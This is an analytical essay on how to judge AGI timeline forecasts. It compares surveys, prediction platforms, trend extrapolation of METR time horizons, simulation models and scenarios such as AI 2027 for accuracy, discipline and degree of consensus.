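No forecast of when AGI will arrive has resolved yet, so the case for trusting one depends on whether skill at forecasting one to three years ahead carries over to much longer periods.

There is some evidence that skilled forecasters can predict events months away. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. But 300 days is short compared with the time until any published date for AGI.

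Evidence on the accuracy of longer-range forecasts accumulates slowly. In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid Metaculus to collect forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress, with horizons from six months to more than six years. About four years later, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covered only 69 of them, because the others had not resolved or had no clear answer.

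The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100. The comparison covers long-run beliefs about risk rather than dates. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. Selecting the most accurate quarter of participants would not have favored either the worried or the unworried side.

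This finding rules out a strong link between forecasting skill and concern about AI, but the study could easily have missed a weak one. With only 38 questions, luck accounts for much of each person's score, which weakens any correlation. Suppose that skill accounts for 40% of the variation in scores and that the true correlation between skill and concern is 0.2. The expected correlation in the data is then 0.2 × √0.4 ≈ 0.13. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant at the 5% level.

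Scoring is also difficult because people who disagree about the distant future often agree about the near one. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. Two camps that give similar answers to the near-term questions will get similar scores under any scoring rule.

Even a question on which the camps differ may settle little. One of the XPT's questions for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%. A reader who now trusts both groups equally would change her mind by very different amounts depending on the answer:

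| Outcome in 2030 | Superforecasters' log loss | Experts' log loss | Her new weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom says that AGI exists | 4.6 | 2.4 | 10% superforecasters, 90% experts |
| He doesn't | 0.01 | 0.09 | 52% superforecasters, 48% experts |

If nothing happens, the superforecasters will score better, but by too little to matter. Each year without AGI also does little to distinguish forecasters with early medians from those with late ones, because both groups mostly agree that arrival in any single year is unlikely. Only an early arrival, or many years without AGI, would clearly show which group forecast better.

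One long-range forecast may already have failed. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI claims to have solved one of them in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the proof holds, the solution came 28 years before the median date and less than two years after the survey. A median of 2054 still allows some chance of a solution by 2026, so each respondent's penalty depends on how much probability they gave to early dates. Todd himself had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which would mean a log loss of 2.7. The case attracts attention because it was so surprising, whereas it takes longer to find out that AI is progressing more slowly than expected. A forecaster who moved every AGI date earlier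 because of this one result would be giving too much weight to early surprises.

### AI systems as forecasters

Developers now enter AI systems in forecasting contests, and these systems could in principle answer far more timeline questions than a panel can. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes the best-known test, ForecastBench, as a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events, whose answers no system can have learned in training. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). AI systems' scores were improving by 0.016 a year, which implied that they would match superforecasters after about 15 months.

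In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* bases this claim on tests that found no significant difference, with p-values from 0.14 to 0.41. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that the two are equal. The institute acknowledges that it last collected the superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and has to adjust statistically for the different questions the AI systems answered.

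Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected to the comparison with a two-year-old human result. Dominus (2026) recounts in *The Copier Line* that the company also pointed to a model whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with prediction-market prices it had been shown. Dominus then compared 527 entries with those prices. On market questions, 442 scored significantly worse than copying the price would have. None, including the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Parity on these questions may therefore mean that people and machines both stayed close to the market prices.

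Professional forecasters and AI systems also score close to each other in live contests on new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be significant. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. In September 2026, an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time.

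Nearly all of this evidence concerns events weeks or months away. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists as an open problem how far forecasting skill extends to less traditional questions. Neither AI systems nor superforecasters have a scored record of long-range forecasts to support their dates for AGI.

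## Comparing the methods on accuracy and discipline

A fair comparison of forecasting methods needs forecasts of the same quantity for the same date, but few exist. The best example is METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, which has been forecast by a survey, a trend extrapolation and a scenario.

### The 80% time horizon at the end of 2026

When LEAP's survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how long the best horizon would be by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

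Over the 8.4 months that remained, a doubling time of seven months, close to METR's long-run figure of 196 days, extends the trend from 1.5 hours to 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours. A doubling time of four months gives 1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) ≈ 6.4 hours. According to the AI Futures Project, a path at AI 2027's speed reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours.

The median expert's answer matches the seven-month trend almost exactly, but the median expert's answer to a related question, an 8-hour horizon in 2030, implies much slower growth. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes 1.2 doublings, so if "2030" means the end of that year, each doubling would take more than three years. The superforecasters' medians imply about 20 months per doubling. These medians come from separate questions, so they may not describe any one panellist's views. Panellists may have had reasons to expect such a slowdown, but it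 would have to start almost immediately after 2026.

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Nearly eight months before the end of the year, that was already above the public's median forecast, and the experts' median was only 10% higher. From this new starting point, the seven-month trend gives 6.7 hours at the end of the year and the four-month trend gives 12, so a forecaster who waited 18 days would have published figures about twice as high.

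Later evidence is less firm. Naam's chart of November 21 still ends with Mythos Preview, though he puts its time horizon at 4 hours. METR's update of November 20, by Kinniment and colleagues, uses a new set of tasks. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, but doesn't give the success rate. Faisal also says that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. METR can still measure time horizons, but it has fewer timed human attempts to support the figures for long tasks.

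If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon is probably between 4 and 7 hours. The 50% horizon was about ten times the 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 times for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives the GPT-5 horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes (tdo, 2025). Naam's figures suggest a longer 80% horizon of about 9 hours. He says that a projection from the Epoch Capabilities Index is 33 times the 16-minute horizon he calculates for OpenAI's real research tasks.

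| Forecast | Hours | If the result is 4 hours | If the result is 9 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP public | 3 | 1.3 times too low | 3 times too low |
| LEAP experts | 3.4 | 1.2 times too low | 2.6 times too low |
| LEAP superforecasters | 3.5 | 1.1 times too low | 2.6 times too low |
| Seven-month doubling from April 20 | 3.4 | 1.2 times too low | 2.6 times too low |
| Four-month doubling from April 20 | 6.4 | 1.6 times too high | 1.4 times too low |
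| AI 2027's speed | 120 | 30 times too high | 13 times too high |

The experts' forecast will prove more accurate than the four-month trend only if the final figure is below about 4.7 hours. METR's measurement error alone could put the figure on either side of that threshold. Lee reports that METR's David Rein has stressed how noisy these measurements are.

The path at AI 2027's speed is far too high on either assumption, but it wasn't its authors' median forecast. It is a central path among the simulation runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The median doubling time in Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation is 4.5 months. If that stays constant, the 15-minute horizon of April 2025 grows to about 6 hours by the end of 2026. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it grows to about 15 hours. Neither figure includes any speed-up from AI doing research. The simulation's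 more ordinary runs could therefore still turn out reasonably accurate.

Cotra's forecasts of the 50% horizon show how hard it is to decide how much weight to give one new measurement. In January 2026, her median for the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, after METR put Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, she guessed over 100 hours, though she doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it. Measured in doublings, the January median will be closer to the final figure than 100 hours is if that figure is below 49 hours. Astra's reported horizon of a working week is below 49 hours, but one more doubling would take the horizon well past it.

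### Looser comparisons

On SWE-bench Verified, AI 2027's forecast for mid-2025 was 10.5 points too high (85% forecast, 74.5% actual). The median forecast in AI Digest's survey for the end of 2025 was about 7 points too high (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), even though the respondents were forecasting about a year ahead and AI 2027 only a few months ahead.

A forecast of no change from the scenario's starting point of 72% would have missed by only 2.5 points, beating the scenario. A no-change forecast would have done slightly worse than the survey, missing by 9 points if it started from the 71.7% that OpenAI's o3 had scored. Both starting points are open to question. Epoch AI notes that the organisers updated the survey's reference scores several weeks after it opened, so some respondents started from 55%. A reader in tdo's thread put the best score when the scenario was published at about 64%,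 which would make the real gain half the predicted one instead of a fifth.

The scenario was more accurate on revenue. It forecast $18 billion for OpenAI, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. The survey's median forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together was $16 billion, just over half of the actual $30.4 billion. But the scenario had an easier target because its figure covered only OpenAI, whose annualised revenue grew from $5.5 billion to about $20 billion in 2025. The other two companies' combined revenue grew much faster, from roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. The scenario was also written several months after the survey's respondents gave their forecasts.

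The scenario also did well on how much AI speeds up AI research. In AI 2027, AI makes progress on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The match is partly a coincidence, because the scenario compares research with and without AI, while METR compares two periods. Other forecasters had expected much less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) The cause of the acceleration is disputed. According to The Indian Express, METR attributes most of it to AI, but Naam cites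 the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

A trend forecast can fail quickly too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits a forecast of how AI models perform without writing out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before answering. Using data up to April 2026, the forecasters predicted that the 50% horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for Astra, released in September 2026, is 15 to 40 minutes. Even the lower limit of their wider range, 8 minutes, is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

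These cases are too few to rank the methods. If each comparison between two equally good methods is a coin toss, one method will win three out of three a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). It would have to win six out of six for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the better method wins 60% of the time, researchers would need about 200 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those comparisons would also have to be independent, but one strong new model can change the results on several AI benchmarks at once.

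The forecasters also had different aims and information. A survey median is meant to be as likely to be too high as too low, while a scenario is one detailed path that may run faster than its writers expect. A proper test would require forecasts from every method on the same day, for the same measures, with the extrapolation rule recorded in advance.

### Five tests of discipline

Until such a test exists, readers can at least check whether a method makes its mistakes visible. A disciplined forecaster records the forecast before the event, makes it specific enough to be proven wrong, lets others reproduce it, revises it by a stated rule, and publishes enough detail for others to find errors.

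| Method | Fixed before the event | Specific enough to fail | Reproducible by others | Revised by a stated rule | Open to discovery of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surveys | Yes: each wave has a date | Partly: benchmarks have a result, but HLMI has no judge | Partly: others can recompute the median, not the opinions | No: each wave collects new opinions | Partly: readers can check the wording, but not most of the reasoning |
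| Platforms | Yes: every forecast has a time stamp | Yes: questions have detailed criteria | Partly: the formula is public, but many reasons aren't | Partly: the site combines forecasts by rule, but people revise as they like | Partly: the site scores resolved questions, but a shift in the median comes without a cause |
| Trends | Only if the forecaster publishes the years and starting point first | Yes: a number and a date | Yes, if the data is public | Yes, if the forecaster refits the same formula | Yes: others can rerun the fit |
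| Models | Yes, if the modellers keep each version | Partly: a wide range of dates rarely fails clearly | Yes, if the code is public | No: modellers change inputs by judgment | Yes: critics can find faults in the code |
| Scenarios | Yes, once in print | Partly: some passages are vague | No: another team would write another story | Partly: the pace multiplier is a formula, but the authors choose its inputs | Partly: dates are easy to check, but the authors do the grading |

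Trend extrapolation does best in the table, but forecasters can easily use it to get the answer they want. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so anyone can recalculate a doubling time. A forecaster can still compare doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days and publish the one that gives the date they prefer. Forecasters can prevent this by stating in advance which years of data they will fit.

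A published path also helps readers find errors. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a reader in tdo's thread compared the model's 80% horizon of 25 minutes with AI 2027's graph, where the superexponential line reached 4 hours by the end of that year. The reader doubted that any model would reach 4 hours by then, and was right, since the record was still 1.5 hours the following April. This was the mistaken graph that didn't come from the simulation, and its faults came to light because AI 2027 included a line that readers could check.

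Secret evidence makes a forecast much harder to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for METR's assessment of the company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes that assessment as the most influential new evidence behind a recent wave of alarm, and quotes Kokotajlo saying that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". METR lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see how much is missing. But if forecasters moved their dates because of the assessment, outsiders can't check whether they moved them by the right amount.

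A rule that forecasters set before the evidence arrives would make such revisions easier to judge. In August, Kokotajlo's formula for coding uplift gave May 2028 for the automated coder. He put uplift at 2, although Anthropic's staff had reported about 4 in April, so he counted roughly a third of the reported gain above 1. In METR's assessment, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Counting a third of that gain gives an uplift of 1 + 11/3 ≈ 4.7, and the wait becomes

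5 × log₂(19 / 3.7) ≈ 12 months,

or until about October 2027. Counting the whole gain cuts the wait to four months. These self-reports come from informal polls and interviews, and being productive isn't the same as coding faster, so neither date is reliable. The example does show why the discount should be on paper before the next poll: the choice moves the date by eight months.

A disciplined forecast can still be inaccurate. The forecast "The best score won't change" passes all five tests but would have done badly on most AI benchmarks since 2022. Discipline matters because without it people can't find out how accurate a method is or tell which part of it failed.

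### Revisions that nobody should be able to predict

If a forecaster expects next year's evidence to raise her probability on average, she should raise it now. Suppose there is a 25% chance that next year's results will raise her probability of AGI by 2040 to 70%, and a 75% chance that they will lower it to 30%. Her probability today should be

0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%.

A forecaster's revisions should average zero, but they needn't be equally likely to go up or down. For example, she will probably revise down by 10 points next year, but a smaller chance of revising up by 30 balances this. A run of small revisions in one direction therefore doesn't prove bias.

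Median dates for AGI move later as years pass without it, so comparisons between older and newer forecasts need to adjust for this. For example, if AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the median is always 13.5 years away, so the median date moves one year later with every year that passes without AGI. When a series of medians moves earlier instead, expectations have shifted by more than the change in dates.

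| Forecast | Median dates, with the year of the forecast | Changes in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 2061 (2016), 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023), 2042 (2024) | −1, −13, −5 |
| AI Impacts, FAOL | 2136 (2016), 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023), 2098 (2024) | +28, −48, −18 |
| Metaculus, AGI | About 2070 (2020), 2039 (2023), 2031 (2025), 2033 (2026) | −31, −8, +2 |

The HLMI date moved earlier all three times. If both directions were equally likely, three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence that researchers react slowly. The sizes of the moves are more suggestive, because in both AI Impacts series the large move of 2023 was followed by a smaller one in the same direction, as slow reactions would produce. If researchers had fully accounted for ChatGPT and GPT-4 by October 2023, the next survey should have been as likely to show later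 dates as earlier ones. But AI also improved during the following year, and that progress may have surprised researchers, which would also explain the second move.

Forecasts of a narrower milestone give better evidence that researchers were slow to react. In 2022, they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. In 2023, they expected it in 2025, although 80,000 Hours thinks AI could perhaps already do it by 2023. If so, later evidence doesn't explain the error, and respondents either didn't know what existing models could do or thought the task required more.

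The Metaculus series doesn't have a dependable direction. Anyone who extended its fall in early 2025 would have expected an even earlier date in 2026, but the median rose by two years. About one of those years could be due to a year passing without AGI. The long fall before that is harder to interpret, because both the group of forecasters and their opinions changed.

LEAP can survey the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 in both mid-2025 and spring 2026. On Nate Silver's ten-point scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. However, 15% of participants (about 40 people) raised their rating by more than a point and 11% (about 29) lowered it by as much,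 a difference that chance could easily produce. One revision can't show a predictable direction, but if the superforecasters' average keeps rising in later waves, they will seem to be reacting too slowly.

Forecasters can also react too strongly. If a forecaster starts at probability *p* and updates correctly until the outcome is known, the squares of the revisions should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. From 50%, that is 0.25. Moving from 50% to 80%, then to 40% and back to 80%, already adds up to 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.41. One such path may reflect unusual news, but a forecaster with many of them is probably giving new results too much weight. Kokotajlo's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, so they don't have a fixed direction. Judging whether they swung too far would require knowing the probability he gave, at each step, to the same event happening by the same date.

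If a reader expects the next AI Impacts survey to give a date earlier than 2042 because researchers react slowly, the reader's own forecast should already be earlier than 2042.

### Using the methods together

The methods work best at different steps of the same forecast. One example is forecasting whether METR will report an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours by the end of 2027.

1. **Write the rule for settling the question.** It should name the set of tasks, say how cheating counts, and name someone to decide if METR stops publishing the figure.

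2. **Calculate the trend before reading other people's forecasts.** From 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026, reaching 40 hours takes 3.7 doublings in just under 20 months, or one every 5.4 months. A seven-month doubling time gives 22 hours by the deadline, and a four-month one gives 96. The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether the average doubling time will be shorter than 5.4 months.

3. **Use surveys and platforms to look for reasons to leave the trend.** LEAP's medians put even an 8-hour horizon in 2028 or 2030, so most of the panel would probably answer no. Their written reasons may include an obstacle that the trend misses. But the panel's forecast for 2026 was nearly overtaken before the survey closed, so its medians shouldn't get much weight here. Suppose the forecaster settles on a 65% chance that doublings will be fast enough.

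4. **Use a scenario to find events that could stop the measurement.** A government might halt training, a company might refuse to let METR test its best model, or METR might change its tasks again. If the forecaster gives all of these together a 20% chance of preventing a qualifying result, the final probability is 0.65 × 0.8 = 52%.

5. **Add a simulation only if the event lies beyond the measure.** This question doesn't need one. A forecast of the automated coder does, because somebody has to assume how long a time horizon it requires. The forecaster should change one input at a time and publish the dates that result, along with any final adjustment by judgment.

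6. **Set the rule for revisions.** After each new record, the forecaster can recalculate the doubling time still needed. If the record is 10 hours at the end of March 2027, two doublings remain in nine months, or one every 4.5 months. The required pace has become faster than 5.4 months, so the probability should fall unless recent doublings have also become faster.

7. **Keep every version and let someone else score it.** Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The scorer should compare the final forecast with the trend calculated in step 2, to see whether the surveys, the scenario and the forecaster's judgment improved on it.

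## Deciding whether there is a consensus

Forecasters can agree about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in some ways but not others. Their median dates may match even when their probability distributions barely overlap, and people whose dates are decades apart may support the same precautions. Readers can check a claim of consensus only if the person making it says which kind of agreement they mean.

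| Kind of agreement | How to test it |
| --- | --- |
| Similar central dates | For one definition, are the medians closer together than the 17 years that a change of answer form produced in 2023? |
| Overlapping distributions | How much probability do the forecasts give to the same years? |
| Same direction | Over the same period, did every group shorten its expected wait? |
| Same preparations | Would people with each forecast choose the same action? |

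### The latest dates, grouped by definition

According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its December 2024 survey, received 2,052 answers and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The response rate was 10%, down from 15% a year earlier. The survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to invite.

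Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a more recent but much smaller poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in October 2026. Of these, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the median respondent expected it between 2029 and 2031.

In the table, the AGI dates for Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland come from the AI Futures Project's January 2026 list. Lifland's date for the automated coder comes from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The forecast by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark appears in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

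| What AI must do | Forecasters | Asked in | 50% date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **All work, including physical work** | | | |
| Every task (HLMI) | AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | 2098 |
| **Mental work** | | | |
| 90% of tasks in each occupation, at the 90th percentile | LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 overall |
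| The same | LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047 if before 2100 |
| Every cognitive task | AI Digest respondents | November 2024–January 2025 | 2030 |
| Virtually all cognitive tasks, at top experts' level | Kokotajlo | January 2026 | December 2030 |
| The same | Lifland | January 2026 | January 2035 |
| A wide range of intellectual tasks, at a well-trained person's level | Cybernews respondents | October 2026 | 2029–2031 |
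| **A fixed set of tests** | | | |
| Weak AGI | Metaculus | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| General AI, including a robotics test | Metaculus | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| **AI development** | | | |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| The same | Lifland | April 2026 | Mid-2030 |
| Build its own successor without help | Clark | May 2026 | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| **The speaker's own idea of AGI** | | | |
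| Human-level AI | Demis Hassabis | 2026 | 2028 or 2029, with no probability |

Experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel answered the same question in the same month, and their medians are three years apart, which is close enough to meet the test of similar central dates. The wider group of forecasts for mental work, with dates from about 2029 to 2057, is too spread out to meet it.

Differences in definition make this disagreement look smaller than it is. If all these forecasters had similar expectations of AI, the harder definitions would have later dates, but they have earlier ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland require AI to match top experts, a higher standard than LEAP's 90th percentile, yet their dates are about 15 to 20 years earlier than the LEAP experts' conditional median. AI Digest's respondents forecast when AI would be able to do every cognitive task, and their date is also 20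 years earlier. HLMI includes physical work and still has an earlier date than LEAP's AGI.

LEAP's question pushes its date later by requiring that the AI be on sale and that more than half of the panel agree it is AGI. Those requirements could plausibly add a few years, but hardly 20, so most of the gap must come from who is forecasting and what they expect.

### How far the curves overlap

A reader can test for overlap without having two complete curves. If F₁(*t*) and F₂(*t*) are two forecasters' probabilities that AGI arrives by year *t*, the share of probability they place on the same dates is at most

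1 − |F₁(*t*) − F₂(*t*)|.

The formula works for any year, so the year with the widest gap gives the strictest limit on overlap. The median LEAP expert gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Metaculus forecasters give at least a 50% chance that AGI as defined in their harder question will arrive by then, so the two forecasts can overlap by at most 70%. These forecasts use different definitions, but a similar gap appears when the definition is the same. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) answered Metaculus's harder question and gave a median 25% chance by 2048. Their forecast overlaps with the current Metaculus forecast by at most 75%.

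Those superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out, which may account for much of the difference, but how each group was selected probably matters too. In 2023, the superforecasting team Samotsvety gave the same event about a 28% chance by 2030. Like the XPT group, its members have strong forecasting records, but 80,000 Hours notes that they were also particularly interested in AI.

The forecasts from Brendan Halstead and the simulation he helped build are much closer. He puts the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%, compared with 70% in the simulation, so the two forecasts overlap by at most 90%. The overlap could be smaller, because the curves could differ more in another year.

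### Half of the variation is disagreement

A forecast for a whole panel can be wide because each expert is unsure or because the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes 49% of the variation to uncertainty within each expert's forecast and 51% to disagreement between experts, across all the questions on which panellists could give a range.

If variation means variance (the square of the standard deviation), the split follows from a standard formula:

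variance of the pooled forecast = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their means.

Suppose one expert expects AGI around 2040 and another around 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Each forecast has a variance of 100, and because the means are each 10 years from the midpoint, the variance between them is also 100. The pooled forecast therefore has a variance of 200, half from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement, and a standard deviation of about 14 years. Its median is 2050, although neither expert thinks 2050 is the most likely date.

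With LEAP's split, a typical expert's own range is about 70% as wide as the panel's (√0.49 = 0.7). An official who consults one expert will therefore underestimate the uncertainty, even if the expert is honest about their own. A larger panel would measure the disagreement more precisely but wouldn't reduce it.

The panel's answers about mathematics show how large the disagreement can be. LEAP asked for the probability that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each. The median expert said 60%, but a quarter said less than 30% and another quarter said more than 81%. The odds implied by 81% are about 10 times those implied by 30%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the top tenth of the 277 experts said 95% or more and the bottom tenth said 10% or less.

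Reporting that "experts think there is a 60% chance" would be misleading, because a quarter of them gave a probability below 30% and another quarter gave one above 81%. The 60% is a useful summary for someone who needs a single number, but it isn't a belief that the experts share. They were just as divided about medicine. The top quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to earn most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%.

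AI Impacts found similar disagreement behind the averages in its 2023 survey, writing in its summary that individuals "disagreed a lot" about both HLMI and FAOL.

### When agreement counts for less

Agreement between forecasters is stronger evidence if they reached their dates separately. Suppose *n* forecasts have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. Averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent forecasts would:

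*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

If the errors of five forecasts have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, averaging them is only as accurate as averaging 5 / 3.4 ≈ 1.5 independent forecasts. If each has a typical error of 10 years, the average has a typical error of 8.2 years, compared with 4.5 if the errors were independent. Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI forecasts, but it is unlikely to be low, because LEAP panellists, Metaculus users and the AI Futures Project all study METR's time horizons.

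Forecasters also adopt one another's estimates. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calculates in two ways how long the speed-up from coding AI takes to double, and gets about 3.5 months both times. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. In the project's simple formula, this changes his date for the automated coder from November 2027 to May 2028. Deferring to well-informed colleagues is reasonable, but a reader who treats Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates as independent evidence counts part of Lifland's judgment twice.

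### Have all the methods moved earlier?

Sarma and colleagues claim that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years, with occasional exceptions among individual forecasters.

Over the full five years, they are broadly right. The median date for Metaculus's harder question moved decades earlier, and AI Impacts' HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2042 between its 2022 and 2024 surveys. But in the year to February 2026, the Metaculus median rose from 2031 to 2033. The wait until the median date grew from six years to seven, and the wait until the date given a 25% chance grew from two years to three.

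The Metaculus date for "weakly general AI" also moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. This counts against the claim that every method points to earlier dates, because it is the easier of the two questions and AI models improved a lot during those months. One possible reason is that the question requires a single system to pass several old tests, including one based on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Developers gain little from entering their newest models in such tests, so the date can move later even while AI improves. In that case, the later date is weak evidence about when AI will be able to do most people's jobs. But forecasters who discount the latest change for this reason should also discount the question's previous moves toward earlier dates.

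Kokotajlo pushed his forecasts later during 2025 and brought them earlier in 2026, so the direction of change depends on which months a reader compares. AI Impacts' newest survey answers are from 2024, so they can't show how researchers' forecasts have changed since. The five-year claim therefore holds, but the available forecasts don't show a common direction after early 2025.

Forecasts of AI's importance by 2040 changed somewhat when LEAP repeated the question. On Nate Silver's ten-point scale, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", such as electricity, rose from 38% to 53% in nine months. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from a "technology of the decade" to a "technology of the century". The averages rose, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% of the experts and superforecasters who answered both times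 stayed within one point of their first forecast.

### Agreement on what to prepare for

People can agree on a precaution without agreeing on when AI will reach a given capability. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say won't. The lack of consensus would be a poor reason to board. This argument works better for cheap precautions, such as the $10 million testing team, than for expensive ones.

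Surveys of researchers suggest that many see enough danger to justify precautions. Portfolio reports that in AI Impacts' newest survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and a quarter gave at least 25%. The question named no date, so people who expect AGI in 2030 and people who expect it in 2090 could give the same answer.

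Choosing priorities is harder. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study in which MIT researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But when they named their three greatest concerns, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5%. (The study counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so its probabilities cover events far less severe than the loss of human control.)

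Researchers who agree that a risk is serious may still disagree about what to do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the group disagreed about how to govern it. In the Cybernews poll, almost four in ten researchers wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced AI, but most didn't choose that option.

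The apparent consensus also depends on who answers the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of people who attended a discussion of AI risk at Harvard University. Before the event, their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe loss of power was between 40% and 60%. The median among AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 was 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, so its high estimates don't show what people elsewhere think.

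### What happens when forecasters argue

If people disagreed only because they had seen different evidence, sharing it should bring their forecasts together. The XPT was a large test of this. As *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains, the organisers rewarded its 169 participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in teams, which later combined superforecasters and subject experts. After four months, neither group had substantially changed the other's views on long-term risk. The median AI expert still thought AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did.

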